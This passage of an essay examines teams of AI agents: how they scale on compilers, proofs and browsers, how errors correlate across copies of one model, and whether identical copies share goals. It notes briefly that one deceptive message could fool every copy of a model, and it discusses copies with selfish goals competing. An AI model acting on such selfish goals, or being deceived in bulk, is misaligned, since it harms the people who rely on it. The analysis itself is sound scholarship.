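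That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Total token use rose with each increase in team size, so eight agents used more tokens than one on the same application. Tokens per agent would fall even if the second agent did nothing useful, as long as it used fewer tokens than the first. The scaling test didn't measure whether larger teams wrote better programs or finished sooner. Wu and two colleagues later designed a team with a coordinator, specialist roles and limited messaging. It produced work about as good as that of existing designs and used about as many tokens, but took longer.

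### Evidence in four hands

Teams ought to be most useful when different members know different things, as in the financial tasks. In August 2026 Anthropic tested a hard case of this, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents must choose between options. The evidence they all have favours a wrong option, and only one or a few of them have the facts that would reveal the right one. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) report that teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

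Psychologists designed this experiment to show how human groups go wrong by discussing what everyone already knows, and the agents made the same mistake. *PACE* includes a version with an open-weight model, in which the debating agents scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

So far this favours the reply. But teams of one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Nobody has explained why, but the result suggests that the weakness is not built into every group of agents. AI teams can also do something a board of directors can't, by giving one agent everything the four agents know. This works only when the evidence is small enough for one agent to read.

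Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) draws a distinction that fits most of these results. Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting back a well-defined result. They struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Companies that build software with agents have found much the same by trial and error.

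### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a team without a leader. Each agent claimed a task by creating a text file named after the task, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and deleted the file. If two agents claimed the same task, the system made the second choose another.

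After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team had written a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, as well as several well-known databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most standard compiler tests.

At first, the work was easy to divide. The tests contained hundreds of small programs that the compiler got wrong, and each agent could take a different one. When those ran out, each agent took a different open-source project. But the agents stopped making progress when they reached the kernel, the core of Linux, because compiling it was one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

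Carlini got the agents making progress again with a new testing procedure. GCC, an established compiler, would compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler would compile the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, further tests with fewer of those files could narrow down the cause. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files at the same time. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together required another method.

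The serial part of a job can therefore sometimes shrink, although Amdahl's formula treats it as fixed. Someone clever enough can sometimes turn a task that seems indivisible into hundreds of small ones. In this case a human did that, and he relied on a finished compiler that already did the job correctly. A team doing something for the first time has no finished version to check its work against.

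The project also reached a limit that more agents did not obviously help with. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. The agents never produced a small enough version of one component needed to start Linux on some processors, so the compiler uses GCC's. A better model had made more difference, since the previous version, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile any large real project. Carlini didn't run the same model with a larger or smaller team, so the project doesn't measure how much the 16 agents gained over one or four.

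### Why equal peers got stuck

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has run hundreds of agents on one project at once. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents in its first teams were peers, as Carlini's were. They coordinated through a shared file, in which each agent looked up what the others were doing and claimed a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could change it at once. Some held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for the lock.

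Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had been altered since the agent read it. This ended the waiting, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes instead, so the project went for long periods without advancing.

The arrangement that worked divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners studied the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without attending to the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. This let hundreds of workers add to the same codebase with few conflicts. In close to a week, they wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code. Another project changed the framework beneath Cursor's own product in just over three weeks, though people still had to review the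 result carefully.

A manager would recognise all of this, which supports the premise that AI groups need organisation for some of the same reasons as human ones. But Cursor also found that it could copy human organisations too closely. It had added an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, as many firms do, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The worker agents could already resolve conflicts themselves.

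Despite the first failure, peers can work together without a leader. Carlini's 16 did, probably partly because each wrote its own small file instead of waiting for a shared one, and because their tests gave them a list of tasks. Some problems that seem to come from group size are software faults that a programmer can fix in an afternoon, while human firms have no equivalent fix for the time meetings take.

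### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community project to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. AI agents completed a formalisation before the project did, in September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that they took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

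Buzzard congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog. He pointed out that the agents had followed an exposition from 1995, while he was formalising a more modern proof, so the two projects' tasks were not quite the same. Even so, dozens of agents did in 11 days something that a community of mathematicians had not finished in two years.

Two months later a much larger team did it again. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes both runs.

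| | September run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh of that |
| Coordination | A purpose-built platform and a researcher's direction | A lead agent, a shared database and standard programming tools |

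In the September project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had and hadn't proved. A platform called Prove2Me solved the problem. It kept a map that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, and any agent could ask which statements were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents didn't interfere with one another's work.

The November team had no Prove2Me, but it had a newer model and a considerable head start. The researchers supplied statements of the theorem and of 59 milestones on the way to it, so the team didn't have to choose the milestones itself, which is a large part of dividing up a proof. They also supplied the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September agents had already proved. Because of these differences, the two runs don't show what happens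 when a team grows from dozens of agents to 1,000.

The token counts allow a rough estimate of why the second run was about nine times faster. It needed only a third as many tokens, which made it three times faster. The agents also wrote three times as fast, together producing about 19,000 tokens a second, compared with 6,300 in September. If "dozens" meant 50, then 20 times as many agents wrote only three times as fast, and some of that gain may have come from the newer model. Writing speed is an imperfect measure of work, because agents also read and wait for the computer to check their proofs. But the estimate doesn't support the idea that 1,000 agents did 20 times the work of 50.

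The second run's output would cost about $80,000 at $40 per million tokens written, the launch price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Reading tokens can add substantially to that cost. Carlini's agents, for example, read 14 tokens for each one they wrote.

The November run is impressive because it functioned at all at that size. One lead agent had 999 helpers, where a human firm would need layers of managers. The database made this possible by letting helpers claim tasks, share notes and record finished work without asking the lead about everything. An earlier limit came from the hardware, not from organisation. When the agents all ran on one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine removed that limit.

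Formalising a known proof suits a team unusually well because the work splits into thousands of pieces and a computer can check each one, so one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed to the rest. Few human institutions do work with both advantages, and much of what firms and governments do has neither.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Discovering a new proof is harder to divide. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description fails, within a finite time. One of the company's internal models produced the proof, and OpenAI also published a version that a computer can check.

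TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the effort as 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent running without a break. If the proof needed that much work, a single instance could not have found it soon enough to be useful, however well it reasoned.

Nobody knows whether running 10,000 agents helped, because OpenAI did not publish a matching run with 100. Most of the agents may have been exploring dead ends or repeating one another, or a single agent may have had the decisive idea on the first day. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026), researchers at New York University and Anthropic also alleged that OpenAI had benefited from leaked details of their research. The allegation has no bearing on whether the proof is correct,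 but if it were true, the agents would have started closer to the answer, and the result would be weaker evidence of what many agents can discover on their own.

### Speed or harder problems?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that running more agents mainly lets a team finish many problems sooner. He finds that the team's ability to solve harder problems grows very slowly with its size, and may stop growing altogether. Forecasts in which AI rapidly improves itself often assume much larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have measured. The gap is visible at 100 agents and becomes enormous when Naam extrapolates to a billion.

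Naam wants more experimental data than exist today, and expects to revise his conclusion if developers find better ways of dividing problems among agents. Either side would also be extrapolating very far if it extended a curve from a few dozen agents to a billion.

One of his supporting figures, from his previous essay, is that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This shows that more AI activity need not produce much more research. It is weaker as a measure of what agents contribute, because AI experiments need processors as well as ideas, and the number of experiments doesn't reflect whether they were better chosen.

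The controlled studies mostly support Naam. Agents that debated the same question gained less than agents that tried again, and Carlini's team was limited by what its model could do. The Fermat runs also fit, since the second team got to the same result as an earlier, smaller team in less time.

The distinction between speed and ability is less clear for Navier–Stokes, because a problem that would take one agent a century is practically out of its reach. Running many copies also helps directly when someone can check the answers. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will succeed. To an outsider, the team would then seem to have solved a harder problem than one agent could.

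The same arithmetic explains why Naam could still be right about larger numbers. If each attempt at the next problem has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail, and the developer would need a billion for the same 63% chance of solving it. Each increase in difficulty multiplies the number of copies required. A slightly better model might raise the chance per attempt to one in 1,000, and then 10,000 agents would be more than enough.

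The economist Noah Smith made a similar reply when he published Naam's essay on his blog. He called the argument interesting but was unsure how much it mattered, since the underlying models were improving so steadily with or without swarms. A month later, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he doubted that the wider debate about self-improving AI was the right one to have. Smith's reply doesn't dispute Naam's claim about numbers, but he attributes the danger to how good each copy is rather than how many there are, which is a different argument from Karnofsky's.

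Naam's claim also supports the reply about human institutions less than it may seem to. Steeply diminishing returns from adding agents would put agents level with people only if the returns from adding people diminished as steeply, and economists' estimates for researchers vary too widely to settle that. None of these studies gave people and agents the same job and enlarged both teams together. Speed is also part of the question. A thousand mathematicians who first met on a Monday morning would not have a finished proof by Tuesday afternoon, because they would still be dividing up the work.

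## Identical copies and shared mistakes

Running 10,000 attempts at a hard proof helps most if the attempts fail for different reasons. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits, so if one can't solve a problem, the rest may fail too. People differ in upbringing, education and career, and this variety may be the main advantage a human group has over a group of copies.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

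In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose voters must choose between two answers, and each has the same chance of being right, above 50%. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

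The 101 voters do so well because their mistakes mostly cancel out. On average about 40 of them are wrong, and the majority fails only if chance raises that number to at least 51. The same theorem implies that if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If all 101 voters take their answer from the same newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, which is no better than a single voter.

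### What a thousand copies are worth

Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Their average correlation, ρ, is 0 if one member's mistake is no guide to another's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. For n voters who are each right with probability p, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who vote correctly, which measures how much luck affects the result:

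variance = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent voters have only the first factor. A correlated group therefore has the same variance as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about five independent voters. A million copies are also equivalent to about five, because the effective number of voters can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Condorcet's 101 voters would be equivalent to 4.8 at this correlation. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 68% of the time.

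The effective number is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right, because groups with the same correlation can differ in how their errors are spread across questions. Imagine two groups of 1,000 copies in which each copy is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.2. The first group finds four questions in nine hard, but each copy still gets those right 60% of the time and the others 96% of the time, so a majority vote is right on nearly every question. The second group finds one question in six misleading. Each copy gets those right only 40% of the time and the others 88% of the time, so the majority is wrong on nearly every misleading question, and its accuracy stays at about 83% however large the group becomes. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, a very large group is wrong as often as it meets a question that each member is more likely to get wrong than right.

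### A team of the best, or a team of clones?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for variety. They published a theorem that, under certain conditions, a group of randomly chosen problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual problem solvers.

In Hong and Page's model, solvers look for the highest point in a landscape. Each uses a fixed search method to climb until it finds nothing higher, and the next solver continues from there. No single solver always reaches the top, but wherever one gets stuck, some other type of solver can climb higher. Hong and Page then draw a huge pool of solvers from a limited number of types. In a pool that large, the best solvers are all of the same type, so a team of them consists of clones that all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team includes every type and always reaches the top.

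The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the assumptions contain the conclusion. They guarantee that, for every obstacle, the random team includes someone who can get past it, and they make the best team clones of a single solver. Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which random teams won, but Thompson attributed that advantage to randomness, which programmers use to keep searches from getting stuck. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) removes the clones, changes other assumptions to ones it describes as realistic, and derives the opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity.

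Thompson's criticism is a good reason not to cite the theorem as proof that a varied committee will beat an expert one. But the theorem assumes clones, which is artificial for people and more realistic for AI copies. If one instance of a model gets stuck, a second may well get stuck in the same place, although it has some chance of escaping because models choose their words partly at random. How much this matters depends on how alike the instances are.

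### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If this pattern continues, using different models will provide less variety as models improve.

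*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best model alone was right 71.8%. Kohli calculates that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if they were independent.

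Those were different models, and copies of one model should be more alike. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated on hard exam questions. The correlation was 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy.

| Group | Average correlation of errors | Most independent voters it could ever be worth |
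|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Six models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Nine models, three sets of sentences (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| People, same three sets (Kohli) | 0.08 to 0.16 | 6 to 12 |

The human row follows from Kohli's estimate that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters. It favors people because the "right" answer to each question was whatever most of 100 people had said. If most of them made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

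In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems and computer programs. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores they assume lie behind the votes, which is usually higher than ρ. The median was 1.00 for repeated votes by one model, and the average was about 0.6 for models from different families. Taking the majority of three votes from one model hardly reduced its losses. This matters for firms that would have some copies check the work of others, because a reviewer that shares the writer's blind spots will approve the writer's mistakes.

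### When there is no right answer

Copies can also be too similar in the ideas they propose. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

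Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did, so some of the effect remains.

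Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 new responses compared time to a river, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity, so a human baseline is necessary. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

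### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

Instances that start with different opinions may still converge by following one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent in a group began with one of two meaningless opinions, chosen at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents had no reason to prefer either opinion and were not told to agree. A run ended when the agents had chosen about ten times each on average.

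For nearly all the models, one formula described the chance of choosing the first option:

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first opinion's lead, as a share of the group, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With a β of 1, the next agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the balance stays roughly the same. With a β of 3.5, it does so 80% of the time, and the lead soon grows until everyone agrees.

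In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, and agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models β fell as groups grew, so each model had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested.

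De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the roughly 200 personal relationships a person can maintain, but that is a different kind of limit, and they did not give people the same task. The experiment also did not test whether agents can resist a majority that is wrong, as Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. When neither option is better, following the majority is harmless and may even help a group act together.

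Following the majority becomes harmful when the majority is wrong. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that, with some small models, groups of agents came to agree confidently on false claims, and that changing which agents could talk to each other had little effect on what a group concluded. But agents do not always agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a single number, though no agent had a stake in which number it was. The groups often failed even when no agent was trying to disrupt them, usually because they stalled or ran out of time, and larger groups did worse. Agents apparently find it much easier to pick the more popular of two options than to negotiate a number.

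### Ways to make copies differ

The easiest way to vary copies is to give them different instructions, but this has had disappointing results on questions with one right answer. When Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the options, the nine models were still worth about 2.2 voters. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94. In competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) instructed models to begin with small cases in some attempts and to work backwards in others, which did not help either. Changing the instructions moved the score by about two points at most, while switching from a smaller model to a larger one added eight.

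Instructions do more to vary answers in open-ended work. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

Different information should help more, because it gives copies different reasons for their answers. The agents that searched separate sources for a financial analysis benefited from this. If 100 copies each interview a different customer, they will bring back 100 different accounts, though they may all misread the same kind of remark. Copies may also become less alike during long tasks, since each sees different files and makes different early choices. Most measurements of correlated errors use short questions that every copy sees in full, so they may overstate how alike agents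 are after a week of separate work.

Further training can change the copies more deeply. A developer could train one copy on case law and another on chemistry, or train 50 copies with different teachers, much as a society does with its students. But each version would need its own training. Once the copies' weights had moved far apart, the developer could no longer average their updates, and the copies would lose one of their fastest ways of sharing what they learn.

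Mixing models from different companies is easier, and Chen found a modest benefit. Three models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When the models differed in quality, mixing usually lowered accuracy because weak models outvoted strong ones. Across 455 combinations of three models on the harder test, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member. There also seems to be little variety among models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 models that answer questions about images are worth fewer than three independent voters.

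*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that variety among agents reliably helped only when they took different routes to correct answers. A firm could easily make its copies disagree by making some of them worse, but that kind of variety would not reliably help.

### People share mistakes too

Two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook will make the same wrong diagnosis. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) points out that banks that use the same risk models can fail together, and that when people can see one another's forecasts, those forecasts become less varied and sometimes less accurate as a group. People also follow majorities, as the agents in De Marzo's experiment did.

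Spiro also measured the errors of three models from 2024 on 568 questions about future events. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro cites earlier work that puts the figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two people who picked numbers at random between 40% and 60% would both be far too low when an event happened and far too high when it didn't. If half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99.

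Even if the human figure is right, the formula also limits people. At a correlation of 0.2, eight billion people answering the same question are worth five independent voters. If copies of one model have a correlation of 0.8, the human advantage is about fourfold, which is valuable but tiny compared with the size of either group. An AI developer could reduce this advantage by mixing models, while people can increase it by asking experts from different fields and keeping their first answers secret.

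Models may have inherited some of their mistakes from people, and people and models that share a bias will not correct each other. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but shared mistakes would not be surprising in systems that learned from human writing.

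### Which tasks need variety

Identical members hurt a group most when it can rely only on its own judgment, such as when forecasting a war, choosing a research programme, or deciding whether a colleague's plan is sound. Agreement among a thousand copies on such a question provides little more evidence than one copy's answer, and it may make a manager overconfident.

Shared mistakes matter much less when something outside the group can recognise a good answer, as a test suite does for a program and a proof checker does for a theorem, because the group then needs only one success. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The 98.4% overstates what a checker could achieve, because the questions were multiple-choice. If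 fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 99% of the time.

Shared blind spots remain a problem even with a perfect checker. When Chen put 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, there were 17 that no model solved. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly when they were multiple choice, but without the options, there were ten that no model got right. The same effect would make the 10,000 attempts at a proof less likely to succeed. Their 63% chance of success assumed that each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance on every problem. If the chance is instead 1 in 5,000 on half of the problems and zero on the rest, the average is unchanged, but the copies solve only 43% of the problems.

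Much of the work in an economy involves neither votes nor searches. A firm that uses 1,000 copies to answer 1,000 customers, or to translate 1,000 manuals, doesn't need the copies to think differently from one another. It may prefer them all to work the same way, as Intel did with its factories.

### One flaw in every copy

Even in routine work, copies fail in a different pattern from people. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 clerks, and each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new rule. If their mistakes are independent, about ten clerks will get it wrong, and a colleague will probably notice. If the office instead uses 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule, most likely none will get it wrong, but there is a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number of errors is the same, but if the copies do fail, about a hundred times as many of them will be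 wrong as in a typical office of clerks.

Kim and colleagues simulated how correlated errors in language models would affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same people for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Human recruiters' rankings would also be related, since some applicants really are better, but an applicant whom one recruiter undervalues can hope that the next has different prejudices. If all 20 firms used copies of one model, an applicant rejected by one firm would gain nothing by applying to the others.

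A flaw that an attacker can exploit is also present in every copy. A fraudster who talks one bank clerk into approving a false payment has to start again with the next clerk, who may be more suspicious. A message that deceives one instance of a model will probably deceive many others with the same instructions, and the fraudster can send it to all of them at once. The developer can also correct the model once and fix every copy that runs the new version, while a bank has to retrain each clerk. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, and other copies of the same model are poorly suited to finding it.

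## Whether copies share goals and cooperate better than people

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but they might also share goals. That would be a large advantage, because human organisations put a lot of effort into getting people with different interests to work towards one result.

### Why conflicts of interest limit firms

Economists call anyone who acts on behalf of someone else an "agent", and the person they act for the "principal". The principal-agent problem is the loss that results when the two have different aims or the agent has better information. For example, a salesperson might earn a bonus on each quarter's revenue. In the last week of the quarter, she can win a contract by offering 40% off, though she knows the customer would pay full price a month later. She gets her bonus and her employer loses 40% of the price. The company could make a manager approve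 every discount, but that takes the manager's time, and the manager knows less about the customer than she does.

Teams also suffer from free-riding. If ten lawyers share their firm's profits equally, and an evening's extra work brings in $1,000, the lawyer who does the work receives $100. A lawyer who values a free evening at $300 will go home. If all ten worked, each would receive $1,000 and be $700 better off. In a firm of 100 partners, the lawyer who did the extra work would receive only $10.

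In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying every service on the market has costs, such as finding suppliers, bargaining with them and writing contracts. A firm avoids some of these costs by employing people who follow instructions. But organising people inside a firm also has costs, which rise as the firm grows. It stops growing when arranging one more activity internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

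Easier internal coordination should therefore produce larger firms. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel observes that coordinating office work across thousands of people was practically impossible five hundred years ago, and that firms are much larger now that they have messaging software and personnel databases. But conflicts of interest are only some of the problems inside a firm. Managers also have too much to keep track of, so they would make bad decisions even if everyone were loyal.

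### The case for loyal copies

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies this reasoning to a company whose workers are all AGIs that try to do what its chief executive wants. Such a company would avoid almost all the coordination costs caused by differences in values, so it could grow far larger than today's firms. Much of the saving would come from honesty. A department that wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate its needs, and a buyer has a reason to hide how much she would pay, but copies with the same values could simply ask each other. Wei Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy, and expects some countries to try it.

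Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that loyalty does not remove the difficulty of communicating. In the large companies where Shah had worked, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that people disagreed with it. Wei Dai suggested running the company as nearly separate divisions, with a chief executive who steps in only when they would gain from acting together. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were probably a larger problem than communication. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that people with perfectly matched values could still coordinate quite badly.

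Shulman describes a more extreme kind of loyalty among emulated people. A superorganism is a group of related emulations who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some might be willing because they would expect to survive as a copy. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might think that being deleted and replaced with a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, especially if other copies could carry on their plans.

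Such a group could replace tired workers with copies saved at their peak. It could also limit copying to protect its profits. Independent emulations with a valuable skill would each be tempted to make more copies of themselves, until competition pushed their wages down to the cost of running them. A superorganism could hold back without needing a court to enforce the restraint. Two rival superorganisms could also police a treaty with joint teams of inspectors. Each side could let the inspectors in without fear of spying, because the teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state and forget what they had seen.

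Emulations who excelled at different jobs would probably come from different people with different values, but Wei Dai thinks copies of an AGI could specialise while keeping the same values.

In Patel's automated Google, copies of the chief executive replace the middle managers. The copies have no private interests, so there is no principal-agent problem inside the firm. But Patel concedes in a footnote that the problem would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI running the firm would know everything about it and the shareholders would know almost nothing. Shareholders would still have to worry about whether the goals the copies shared matched their own.

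### One goal in two copies

All three arguments need copies to have the same goals, but copies with the same weights can want different things, depending on the kind of goal they have. Two copies that want the project to succeed want the same outcome. But if each copy's goal is "I am rewarded", each wants the reward for itself, so they may compete for it even though they would describe their goals in the same words.

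The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, the results are:

| Choices | First copy gets | Second copy gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both copies want the highest possible total, each should cooperate whatever the other does. Cooperating makes the total 6 instead of 5 if the other copy cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if it defects.

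If two copies play a prisoner's dilemma and each wants points for itself, each does better by defecting. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 point each, although their weights are identical. An example in the discussion of Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* shows that copying can also lead a selfish agent to act against its own earlier wishes. Before being copied, the agent would want either future copy to give up 1 unit of pleasure so that the other could have 2, but after the copying, the copy that has to choose takes the 1 unit for itself.

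Selfish copies might still cooperate if they know how alike they are. According to evidential decision theory, a copy should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. If the probability that both make the same choice is q, cooperating brings an average of 3q points and defecting brings q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under causal decision theory, even a copy that was certain of a match should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's.

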